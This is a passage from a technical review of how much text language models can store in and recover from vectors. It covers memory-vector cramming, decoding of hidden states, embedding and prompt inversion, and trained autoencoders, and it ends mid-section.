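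Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a similar constancy when they varied how much preceding text the model could read. They gave SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, between 128 and 1,024 tokens of a book to read normally and fitted a vector only to the passage that followed. The vector's information gain stayed between 1,154 and 1,255 bits, compared with 1,208 bits without any preceding text. The model reproduced about 360 tokens with the preceding text, compared with 335 without it.

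### About 1.2 bits per number

A gain of 4,866 bits is about 1.2 bits for each of the vector's 4,096 numbers, although each number takes up 16 bits of storage.

Kuratov and colleagues define information gain in bits, but their figures may be in nats, because PyTorch, the software they used, computes cross-entropy in nats by default. If they didn't convert the results, the gain of 4,866 for Llama-3.1-8B would be about 7,020 bits, or 1.7 per number in the vector. A rough check suggests that the figures are in bits. In the experiments by Tarasov and colleagues, the information gain on perfectly reproduced book passages was about 3.7 bits per token for Llama-3.2-1B, 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. At these rates, gains of 2,120, 3,292 and 4,866 bits should be enough for about 570, 970 and 1,600 tokens, close to the measured 512, 1,024 and 1,568. If the gains were in nats, they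 should be enough for about 820, 1,390 and 2,300 tokens, and all three models would have passed at the next length tested. None did.

How full the vector is depends on whether one counts tokens or bits. Kuratov and colleagues count tokens, defining capacity utilisation as the token gain divided by the counting limit. For Llama-3.1-8B on books, this is 1,094 out of about 3,860, or 28 per cent. On random words it is 16 per cent. In bits, the two results are almost the same, at 7.4 per cent of the vector's 65,536 bits for books and 6.9 per cent for random words. The two measures differ because the counting limit allows 17 bits for every token, while the model needs far fewer bits for each token in a book. The figure in bits is therefore the better guide to how much of the vector the model can use.

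Utilisation measured in tokens rises with model size in the Llama family, from 22 to 28 per cent, and in Mamba, from 8 to 17 per cent, but falls in Pythia, from 9 to 6 per cent. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia models may be under-trained, and that utilisation could indicate how well a model has been trained.

The compression factor of 1,568 refers to the number of positions in the model's input, not to disk space. The vector for 1,568 tokens takes up 8 KiB, more than the plain text. An ordinary compression program such as zlib shrinks the same kind of books by a factor of 2.3. Arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to encode text compactly, shrinks them by a factor of 6.8 with Pythia-160M.

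### When every token has to be right

A text can pass the 99 per cent test with several wrong tokens, and their position matters a great deal. Tarasov and colleagues found that almost all errors fell on the first two tokens. In one experiment, they fitted vectors to 512-token passages in Llama-3.2-1B and reached 99.80 per cent accuracy under teacher forcing, or about one wrong token per passage. When the model generated text freely from the same vectors, only 1.5 per cent of its tokens were right, because after a wrong start it was continuing a different text.

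The first token may be especially hard to predict because the model has only the vector to use. For later tokens, the preceding tokens also indicate which part of the stored passage comes next.

In free writing at 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got an average of 1.3 per cent of tokens right in one run and 40 per cent in another. The standard deviation in the second run was 49 percentage points, which suggests that the model reproduced some passages in full and failed almost immediately on others.

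To get exact copies, Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the text gradually. They first fitted a vector to the first token alone. Once the model reproduced it, they added the second token and continued from the vector they had, repeating this for each later token. They allowed up to 1,000 steps for each new token and 10,000 in total. A text that reaches 100 per cent accuracy under teacher forcing also comes out perfectly in greedy decoding, because each correct token gives the model the correct input for the next.

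With this method, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 402 tokens on average, Llama-3.2-3B reproduced 902, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,438. A separate run gave 1,064 for the 8B model, possibly because it used fewer texts. Exact copying therefore lowers the capacity, but most of it remains.

Meyer and colleagues also required exact copies in the experiments they used to check their bounds. They fitted one to five memory vectors in 3,000 steps, had the model generate text greedily, and counted a success only if every token matched. Each setting had 20 texts, either passages from PG-19 or strings of random tokens. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. The length at which half of the texts were copied exactly grew linearly with the number of vectors. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a straight line accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation on books and 99.5 per cent on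 random tokens, though each line had only five points.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the slope is about 138 tokens per vector, far below the 512 in the original experiment, even though the model and the source of the texts are the same.

| Experiment with Llama-3.2-1B | Test | Maximum steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues | 99 per cent, teacher forcing | 5,000 | 512 tokens |
| Tarasov and colleagues, fixed length | Greedy decoding of 512 tokens | 10,000 | 1.5 per cent of tokens right |
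| Tarasov and colleagues, growing length | Exact copy, greedy decoding | 10,000 | 402 tokens on average |
| Meyer and colleagues | Exact copy of half the texts, greedy decoding | 3,000 | about 138 tokens per added vector |

The stricter test explains part of the gap, since a single early error is enough to ruin a 512-token passage. It can't explain the whole gap, because some vectors do reproduce about 402 tokens exactly. The rest is probably due to how the vectors were optimised. Meyer and colleagues used fewer steps than Tarasov and colleagues and a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and they fitted each text at its full length from the start. The slope over several vectors may also differ from the capacity of one. Llama-3.2-1B also gained less than proportionally from extra vectors in the original experiment.

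The replication agrees with the original for the two smallest Pythia models. The slides by Meyer and colleagues list slopes of 90 and 111 tokens, compared with decoding capacities of 80 and 96. For Pythia-1B, the slides give a slope of 137 in a graph and 261 in a table, so it is unclear what the replication found for that model.

### How much depends on the search

Optimisation can fail to find a suitable vector even when one exists, so all these measured capacities are lower bounds, and some are far below the true values.

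Pythia-1.4B shows the effect of the learning rate most clearly. When Tarasov and colleagues varied the rate, the model's exact capacity rose from 188 tokens at 0.01 to 274 at 0.1, 544 at 0.5 and 558 at 1.0. Kuratov and colleagues had used 0.01 for every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the learning rate mattered much less, and 0.01 did as well as any other value.

This undermines the comparison between Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B, whose different results Kuratov and colleagues attributed to the quality of pre-training. In the main experiment by Tarasov and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 430 tokens exactly with a learning rate of 0.5, slightly more than the 402 that Llama-3.2-1B reproduced with 0.1. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from a learning rate that suited one model better than the other. A learning rate of 0.5 doesn't help every model, however, and Pythia-160M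 stored only 11 tokens with it.

The form of the search matters as well. Instead of adjusting the memory vector $e$ directly, Tarasov and colleagues wrote it as

$$e = Wz + b,$$

where $z$ is a much shorter list of numbers, and adjusted $W$, $z$ and $b$ together. The finished vector has the same size as before, so its counting limit doesn't change. Yet the exact capacity of SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 335 to 957 tokens, and that of Gemma-3-4B from 214 to 697. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1,438 to 1,697 tokens. It thus reproduced more text without any errors than it had in the original experiment with a few errors allowed.

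Capacity also depends on the network that reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly to repair the damage, and measured how much text they could reproduce. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that a model's width determines how much it can store, while its depth helps to unpack what is stored.

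That fits the Qwen models, but the same experiment has exceptions. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24. Its two-layer version reproduced 241 tokens, compared with 180 for the two-layer version of the much larger Qwen3-8B. All these runs used a learning rate of 0.1, so some of the differences may again come from the search.

### One text, many vectors

Repeated searches for a vector that encodes the same text can produce very different vectors. Kuratov and colleagues fitted vectors to 64-token passages from government reports, repeating the search for each passage from different random starting values. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two vectors for the same passage almost never scored above 0.8, and were often no more alike than vectors for different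 passages. Tarasov and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors even when two searches began at the same point and differed only in their learning rate.

Llama-3.1-8B can have $2^{65{,}536}$ different memory vectors, but a budget of 4,866 bits can distinguish only about $2^{4{,}866}$ texts, so many vectors could store the same text. Kuratov and colleagues point out that such duplicates are one way a vector's bits are wasted, since an ideal code would use each vector for a different text.

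Kuratov and colleagues took pairs of vectors that each reproduced the same passage perfectly and tested points on the straight line between them. Every line they examined included points where the model made errors, so the solutions don't form one simple region. This could be a problem for a network trained to produce such vectors, because a vector between two correct ones may be wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues also looked for a common structure across texts. Using SmolLM2-1.7B and the formula above, they fitted vectors to 50 passages that shared a single $W$ and $b$, so only the 256 numbers in $z$ were specific to each passage. The average was 742 tokens per passage. When they kept $W$ and $b$ fixed and fitted only $z$ to 50 new passages, the average fell to about 9 tokens, because $W$ and $b$ had been fitted to the first 50 passages and were almost useless for others.

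In ordinary cramming, the model writes one token at a time, and each token helps it find the next. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, by Mezentsev and Oseledets, removes this help by having frozen models produce the whole text in a single pass from two optimised vectors, called proto-tokens. The models still got hundreds of tokens right. Earlier output is therefore not essential for reading out a stored passage.

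They also found many solutions for each text, but in their experiments these solutions were connected and lay in a limited region. This is compatible with the errors on straight lines, since a curved path between two solutions can stay within the region even when a straight one leaves it. Mezentsev and Oseledets are optimistic about training an encoder to produce such vectors. The failure of the shared $W$ and $b$ suggests that this won't be easy, though it rules out only one very simple kind of common code.

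### Whether a model can use what the vector stores

A model may not produce similar vectors when it reads, and it may be able to reproduce a text from a vector without being able to work with it. Tarasov and colleagues tested the second possibility on two sets of multiple-choice questions. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. For each question, they fitted a memory vector to the text before the answer. They then put the vector in front of that text, which the model could still read as usual, and checked which of four answers the model rated most likely.

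Adding the vector lowered accuracy, even though the original text was still there and a vector that merely repeated it should have done no harm. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62 to 41 per cent on HellaSwag and from 64 to 43 per cent on ARC-Easy. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Pythia-1.4B lost less, falling from 44 to 38 per cent on HellaSwag and from 53 to 49 per cent on ARC-Easy. These scores include only questions for which the vector reproduced the text perfectly, so imperfect vectors weren't the cause.

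The damage was worse when the model had to write an answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, accuracy fell to almost zero and none of the answers was in a usable form. A random vector in the same place left accuracy nearly unchanged, so the harm comes from what the search does to the vector and not simply from an unfamiliar input.

Attention may be the cause. In some layers, the memory vector receives between 20 and 60 per cent of all attention, which could leave too little for the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the vector in chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Blocking it in any single late layer, where the vector receives the most attention, had little effect. When they blocked it in the first several layers together, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the stored text. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B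 behaved the same way.

The model thus reads the stored text in its early layers, and the vector disrupts the model's other work in those same layers. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector steers the model towards one output, without necessarily representing the text in a form the model can use for anything else. This isn't surprising, because the search rewards only correct reproduction. They leave open whether another vector could both reproduce a text exactly and convey its meaning to the model.

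## What trained models keep of earlier tokens

When a model reads a text normally, the vectors it computes may contain much less of the text than a vector fitted to it would. Badger measured how much of the text they contain by trying to rebuild whole texts from the last vector alone.

### Rebuilding a text from one vector

Badger freezes a trained model and keeps only the last layer's hidden vector at the last token of a text. A linear projection expands this vector into one input vector for every token of the text. A second network, the decoder, uses these inputs to predict the token at every position. The decoder usually has the same size and architecture as the model under test. Badger trains the projection and the decoder on many texts and tests them on new ones. The decoder never receives a true token, so its correct predictions come either from the vector or from general regularities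 of the language.

He reports two scores. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the decoder names the right token. The entropy ratio compares the decoder's cross-entropy $H$ with $H_0$, the cross-entropy of a uniform guess over the vocabulary:

$$H_r = 1 - \frac{H}{H_0}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. Badger's own models use a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, for which $H_0$ is 9.03 nats. A decoder with a cross-entropy of 6.214 nats then scores 1 − 6.214/9.03, or about 0.31.

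The entropy ratio can rise without much change in accuracy. If a vector records only that a text is about hospitals, the decoder can give medical words a higher probability at every position, but it can rarely determine which of them belongs where.

Badger first tested small models he had trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Some were transformers, and others were masked mixers, which replace attention with learned weights that don't depend on the text. The table shows the results for texts of 512 tokens.

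| Training | Transformer: entropy ratio | Transformer: accuracy | Mixer: entropy ratio | Mixer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.264 | 4.67% | 0.343 | 4.67% |
| Next-token prediction | 0.31 | 5.01% | 0.356 | 5.48% |
| Next-token prediction, then search | 0.29 | 5.29% | 0.381 | 5.45% |

Training a transformer to predict the next token raised the accuracy by a third of a percentage point, or fewer than two more tokens out of 512. Further training for search, where one vector has to represent a whole document, made little difference. Badger suggests that this explains why search models do so badly on tests such as LIMIT, whose queries can be about any detail of a document. He thinks the vectors have enough room for such details, but the usual training doesn't make the models store them.

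He then tested three public models that are 5 to 14 times larger than his own transformers. Two of them, Llama and Qwen3, were also trained with more than 1,000 times as much computation. The third, BERT large, is an older Google model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Each cell gives the entropy ratio, followed by the token accuracy.

| Length of text | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B | BERT large | BERT large, mathematical text |
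|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.665 (34.8%) | 0.614 (35.7%) | 0.719 (40.2%) | 0.891 (72.3%) |
| 64 tokens | 0.490 (11.2%) | 0.459 (12.7%) | 0.481 (11.6%) | 0.641 (26.8%) |
| 256 tokens | 0.434 (6.0%) | 0.414 (6.6%) | 0.406 (6.6%) | 0.528 (12.6%) |
| 512 tokens | 0.419 (5.3%) | 0.402 (5.6%) | 0.376 (6.0%) | 0.491 (9.6%) |

The Llama model in Badger's paper is presumably Llama-3.2-1B, although the paper also calls it Llama 3.1. Kuratov and colleagues had this model reproduce 512 tokens of book text from one optimised vector. Badger's decoder correctly recovered 27 of 512 tokens of web text from the vector that the model itself had computed for them.

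### The score without any memory

The decoder probably got most of those 27 tokens right by chance. If a vector contains nothing useful, the decoder does best by predicting the most common token at every position, which will sometimes be correct. The two untrained models in the first table have different architectures but the same accuracy, 4.67 per cent, which suggests that their decoders did little more than predict the most common token.

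A better measure of memory is how far a score exceeds this baseline. If we subtract the baseline of 4.67 per cent from the accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B, the decoder recovered about 5.0 tokens from texts of 16 tokens, 5.1 from 64, 5.0 from 256 and 4.8 from 512. The figures fall from 4.8 to 3.2 for Llama and lie between 4.4 and 6.6 for BERT. On this estimate, the decoder recovers roughly the same small number of tokens however long the text is, so the percentage falls as the text gets longer.

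The estimate is much less certain for long texts. The baseline comes from Badger's small models, and the most common token may be more or less frequent with the public models' vocabularies. An error of one percentage point in the baseline changes the result by only 0.16 tokens at length 16, but by five tokens at length 512. The scores also don't show whether the recovered tokens are the last few of the text or are spread throughout it.

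The entropy ratio needs a similar correction, because a decoder can beat a uniform guess by learning how common each token is. Suppose token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common token is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 8,192 tokens, a decoder that outputs these frequencies at every position has a cross-entropy of about 6.5 nats and an entropy ratio of 0.28. The untrained transformer scored 0.264, so its vector probably gave the decoder almost no information. The trained transformer scored only slightly better, at 0.31.

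The entropy ratio is not quite comparable across vocabularies of different sizes, although Badger intended it to be. The same calculation gives 0.31 for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The true baseline for Llama is probably higher still, because English web pages rarely use the many tokens Llama's vocabulary has for other languages. So at least part of the difference between Llama's 0.419 and the small transformer's 0.31 has nothing to do with memory.

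The entropy ratio also can't be reliably converted into a number of stored bits, because adding up the gains across tokens can count the same information many times. Compared with the untrained transformer, the trained one lowers the decoder's cross-entropy by 0.43 nats per token, or about 320 bits over 512 tokens. But if the vector records the topic of the text, that fact alone makes the tokens at all 512 positions a little easier to predict. The information gain that Kuratov and colleagues measured largely avoids this problem, because their model could already infer the topic from the correct earlier tokens.

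The results on mathematical text support Badger's view that less varied text is easier to recover. Part of the improvement may again come from a higher baseline, since mathematical texts often repeat the same digits and symbols, but this can hardly explain an accuracy of 72 per cent at 16 tokens.

### How much depends on the decoder

The decoder gets limited training, and a better one might recover more. To see how much the method misses, Badger applied it to autoencoders, models trained to compress a text into a vector and rebuild it. A transformer autoencoder rebuilt 43.3 per cent of the tokens in 512-token texts. When he froze its encoder and trained a new decoder from scratch, it rebuilt 33.5 per cent. For mixers, the accuracy fell from 91.8 to 77.0 per cent. The method thus recovers most of the information in these vectors.

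A decoder may recover less from the vectors of ordinary language models than from those of an autoencoder. An autoencoder's training shapes its vectors so that a decoder can read them, while a model trained on next-token prediction could store the same information in a form that is much harder to learn to read. However, when Badger tested his own small models, he made the decoder's task easier by letting the layer that turns tokens into vectors continue to train along with the decoder.

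Experiments with text embeddings show that the decoding method can matter a lot. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced vec2text, a method that recovers a text from the single vector an embedding model computes for it. As *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) explains, one network writes a first guess from the vector. A corrector network then receives this guess, its embedding and the target embedding, and writes a better guess. This step can be repeated many times.

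*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiment on texts of 32 tokens. The first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, 59 per cent of the texts were recovered exactly, and with a search that kept several candidate texts at each round, 94 per cent were. The original experiment had reached 92 per cent. The embeddings were the same throughout, so the errors in the first guesses didn't show that the embeddings lacked the exact texts.

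Badger's decoder also makes a single guess, so his figures could be much too low, at least for short texts. But the comparison is limited because these embedding models combine the vectors of all positions into one, so every token contributes directly to the result, while in a next-token model earlier tokens can reach the last vector only through attention. The original vec2text experiments also recovered only part of the information in texts of up to 128 tokens, and didn't test longer ones.

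### Prompts recovered from probabilities

Another early experiment recovered far more from a language model than Badger did. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a language model with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2 7B assigned to possible next tokens. T5 recovered 27 per cent of prompts exactly.

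The probabilities contain essentially the same information as the hidden vector that Badger used. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves this in a few lines. Let $h$ be the final hidden vector and $w_i$ the row of the output matrix for token $i$. The softmax makes each probability proportional to $e^{w_i\cdot h}$, so the ratio of two probabilities satisfies

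$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_1} = (w_i - w_1)\cdot h.$$

Each ratio gives one linear equation for $h$. Solving for a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 independent equations, and the vocabulary provides more than enough. Anyone who has the probabilities and the output matrix can therefore calculate the vector.

Badger suggests that the prompts in this experiment were easier to recover because they were shorter and more alike. They had at most 64 tokens and came from a collection of 2.33 million instructions, part of which Morris and colleagues had used to train T5. On prompts from other sources, exact recovery fell to 10.5 per cent for coding tasks and 6.3 per cent for conversations. Badger's own results are also better for short or uniform texts.

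But Badger's decoder got only about 11 to 13 per cent of tokens right even in web texts of 64 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The decoders also worked differently. T5 had already learned to write English, and it produced the prompt one token at a time, using each token to help predict the next. Badger's decoder had to predict every position without seeing any tokens.

The two experiments also measured success differently. Besides exact matches, Morris and colleagues report a token F1 score of 78 out of 100, which measures how many tokens the two texts share, regardless of order. Badger counts a token as correct only if it is in the right position. If a decoder leaves out one word near the beginning and gets everything else right, its F1 score hardly changes, but nearly every later token counts as wrong in Badger's test.

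A high F1 score also doesn't require much detail about the prompt. Morris and colleagues trained another network to guess the prompt from the chat version's written answer alone, and it reached an F1 score of 65, compared with 76 for the network that used the chat version's probabilities. But the network that saw only the answer never recovered a prompt exactly, while the other did so for 23 per cent of prompts.

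Morris and colleagues also tested more directly whether an early word leaves a trace in the last vector. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities at various distances from the change. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of likely tokens were almost unchanged. A bit-by-bit comparison at 16-bit precision still showed differences, mainly among unlikely tokens. The word had therefore left a trace, though it was too small to change which token the model would predict.

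### Different vectors, unreadable texts

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different last vectors, and even such faint traces are enough for this to hold. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, an especially smooth kind of function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head focus on the position where they differ. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one, and the proof also shows that gradient descent preserves this separation.

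Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances in real models, counting two vectors as identical if they were less than one millionth apart. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest last vectors in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. After the first layer, the smallest distance was only 0.001.

These tests provide little evidence about memory for early tokens, because two prompts drawn at random from web pages, encyclopedia articles and code usually differ in many places, including near the end. In a larger test, Nikolaou and colleagues took ten prompts, added every possible token to the end of each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs. That total matches the number of pairs if each prompt's versions are compared only with each other, and those versions differ only in the last token. A harder test would use long prompts that differ in a single early word, as the synonym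 experiment did.

The recovery algorithm SIPIT goes through the vectors of all positions in order and, at each position, keeps the candidate token whose vector matches. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average.

SIPIT needs the vector at every position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so with all the vectors for a 20-token prompt, SIPIT has to try at most 20 × 50,257 candidates, or about a million. With only the last vector, the first token can't be confirmed until the rest of the prompt is in place, so an exhaustive search would have to try about $10^{94}$ complete prompts. The theorem guarantees that exactly one of them matches, but it doesn't guarantee a practical way to find it.

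Even with a vector for every position, how many prompts can be recovered depends on the search method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested 10-token prompts on GPT-2 Small. They adjusted an artificial input vector until the model's output came close to the target, and only then looked for the nearest real token. This recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly with 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5 per cent with 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison and was much faster.

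Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when an attempt to read a hidden vector fails, the information isn't missing. Badger accepts that models give different vectors to practically all the texts in a dataset, but he calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computation. They therefore disagree about what it means for a vector to contain a text. Badger's definition is more relevant to what a model can use, because the model's own layers also have limited computation and precision. But whether someone can recover a text is still a different question from what the model can use, since a decoder trained for a day may find information that the model never uses, or miss information that it does.

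### Which information a vector keeps

To predict a text well, a model only has to keep what the earlier tokens imply about the rest of the text, not the tokens themselves. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial data for which they could calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would need.

Their data came from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. Someone who sees only the tokens usually can't be certain of the current state. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. When a new token $x$ arrives, the belief state changes from $\eta$ to

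$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $x$. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their example processes repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. In both situations the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certainly 0 in the first situation and has a three-quarters probability of being 1 in the second. A good predictor must therefore distinguish the two situations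 even though they give the same probabilities for the next token.

Once the observer knows the position in the cycle, the earlier digits no longer help predict later ones. Many different inputs then lead to the same belief state, and an ideal memory would not need to store which of them occurred.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with vectors of 64 numbers, on a process with three hidden states. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the last layer's vector. The possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression reproduced it closely, even for the 80 per cent of inputs that they had held back. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression found no pattern. The transformer had learned to compress its earlier input into a summary suited to prediction.

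Another process emitted two random bits and then a third bit that depended on whether the first two were equal. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next token. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues combined the vectors from all layers. They suggest that a model can drop distinctions before the last layer if these don't affect the next token.

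Badger's decoder uses only the last layer's output. A transformer computes each layer's keys and values from the vectors that enter that layer, so attention at later positions never uses the last layer's output. Information that is useful only for later predictions may therefore be present in the middle layers and gone by the last. Badger's figures describe the vector used to predict the next token, and other vectors at the same position could contain more of the earlier text.

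Transformers can also keep information that is no longer useful. In a later toy experiment, a researcher trained small transformers on sequences in which the result of a coin flip affected the tokens for a while and then became irrelevant. The result could still be read from the hidden vector long afterward. Removing it then didn't change the model's predictions, while removing it earlier made them much worse. Narrower vectors alone didn't make the model drop the outdated result, possibly because attention could read it from the context again. Models with narrow vectors did lose information when the sequences contained several outdated coin flips, and they lost the oldest first. The experiment was small and informal, but it suggests that transformers don't actively clear out useless information and lose it only when space runs short.

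### How many words are active at once

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Anthropic, gives some evidence from large models in use, the company's own Claude models. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the hidden vector that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They then approximated hidden vectors as sums of a few of these directions. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active at once. The active directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden vectors.

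The researchers then gave Claude lists of 80 words separated by commas and checked which words were active at each comma. They counted a word as active if its direction ranked among the top 25 in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already in the list were active at any given comma, mostly the most recent ones. This number didn't grow as the list got longer. In any single layer, only one or two were active.

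Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the first few animals in a list of animals, nearly all 80 animal words were active, including those the model hadn't reached yet. The model can't have kept those from earlier tokens, so their activity must reflect the category. When the list switched to a new category, the old words stopped being active within a few tokens.

Six words is close to the handful of tokens that Badger's decoder seems to recover, but this may be a coincidence. He tested much smaller models and counted tokens in their exact positions, while Anthropic looked for words that a model is ready to produce. More than 90 per cent of the variation lies outside these directions, and some of it may encode earlier words in another form.

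Claude can also use details from a text without keeping them active in this way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that Claude still found facts in passages about as well after the researchers removed the most active of these directions at every point in a text. Its summaries, however, became worse than those of a much smaller model. A likely reason is that attention can look up a single fact when the model needs it to answer a question, whereas a summary has to combine information from many places.

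## Training models to compress text into vectors

Next-token prediction doesn't train a model to keep a whole text in one vector, which may be the main reason ordinary vectors retain so little. One way to test this is to train an autoencoder to store text. Training adjusts an encoder and a decoder together, over many texts, so that the decoder can restore each text from the encoder's vector. The trained encoder then computes the vector for a new text in a single pass, whereas the procedure of Kuratov and colleagues needs a new search for every text.

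### Autoencoders

Badger trained autoencoders on educational web pages. The decoder received only the encoder's last hidden vector and predicted all the tokens at once. Some models were transformers and others were masked mixers, which use fixed weights instead of attention. The table shows the share of tokens the models restored in new texts.

| Length of text | Transformer, 512 numbers per vector | Masked mixer, 1,024 numbers per vector |
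|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 512 tokens | 43.3% | 91.8% |

Badger could recover only about 5 per cent of a 512-token text from models of the same two kinds trained to predict the next token. The vectors can hold far more, so the poor recall comes mostly from the training goal.

The mixer's vector is twice as long as the transformer's, so the table doesn't compare the architectures on equal terms. Badger chose the widths so that the two models would take similar resources to train. His vocabulary has about 8,000 tokens, or 13 bits per token, which puts the counting limit at about 630 tokens for the transformer's vector and 1,260 for the mixer's. A text of 512 tokens is therefore much closer to the transformer's limit. But his longer write-up, *Language Mixers IV*, also compares models of equal width, and the transformers still learned much more slowly.

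Part of the transformer's difficulty comes from how its decoder receives the vector. The simplest method is to repeat the vector at every position, but attention then averages identical values, which leaves little to distinguish one position from another. Badger got better results by giving each position a different slice of the vector. When a transformer was paired with a different architecture, it did worse as the decoder than as the encoder, which supports this explanation.

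*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that autoencoders with much shorter vectors still had high cross-entropy at the end of training, although it was falling. In one such experiment in *Language Mixers IV*, a vector of 128 numbers had to store 512 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the vector has 2,048 bits. A small language model needs about 3.75 bits per token for these web pages, or 1,920 bits for the whole text, so the encoder would have had to use almost every bit of the vector.

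### Random tokens

A vector of 1,024 numbers could store 512 tokens with a simple code. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 8,000, so the encoder could write one token into each of the first 512 numbers. This code would work equally well for prose and nonsense.

Badger's autoencoders did not learn to compress arbitrary token sequences. When he gave trained models sequences of random tokens, the cross-entropy was higher than for an untrained network, so the decoder did worse than blind guessing. He then trained a mixer autoencoder on random tokens from the start, and its cross-entropy hardly fell.

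Lack of space can't explain this failure, because 512 random tokens need only about 6,600 of the vector's 16,384 bits. Meyer and colleagues also got language models to reproduce random tokens exactly from optimised vectors. Vectors that store random text therefore exist, but the trained encoder doesn't produce them. It relies on the regularities of ordinary text. Names, numbers and passwords have few such regularities, so an autoencoder's vector probably loses them first.

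*Language Mixers IV* also tests how precisely the decoder reads the numbers in the vector. In a related model, rounding them from 16 bits to 8 raised the cross-entropy from 2.13 to 2.47 nats. Badger then trained models with a little random noise added to the vector, which forced the encoder to keep the vectors for different messages further apart. In the best of these models, the same rounding raised the cross-entropy only from 2.420 to 2.423, so half of the bits were unnecessary.

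### Memory models and the copy tests

Unlike an autoencoder, which can only repeat a text, Badger's memory models predict what comes next, using the vectors in place of earlier text. In a typical experiment, he divided 1,024 tokens into four chunks of 256. The encoder turned each chunk into one memory vector without seeing the other chunks, so it could process them in parallel. To predict a token in the fourth chunk, the decoder used the memory vectors of the first three chunks and the tokens before it in the fourth.

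This could save a great deal of computation. Attention over $n$ tokens takes about $n^2$ comparisons. With $s$ chunks, the encoder needs $s(n/s)^2 = n^2/s$ and the decoder about $s^2$ for the memory vectors. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$s = n^{2/3}, \qquad \text{with about } n^{4/3} \text{ comparisons each.}$$

For a million tokens, that means 10,000 chunks of 100 tokens and about $10^8$ comparisons instead of $10^{12}$.

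The memory models that Badger trained on next-token prediction did better than the same models without memory vectors. The mixer learned almost as efficiently as one that read the full text. But a model can score well on next-token prediction even if its vectors contain little of the text.

The copy test measures more directly what the decoder can get from the memory vectors. The input contains a 512-token text twice, the first time only as memory vectors, and the decoder repeats the text with the correct earlier tokens of the second copy in view. The blank-copy test hides those tokens too.

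Badger compared models trained only on next-token prediction with models trained on a combined objective, the sum of two cross-entropies:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}.$$

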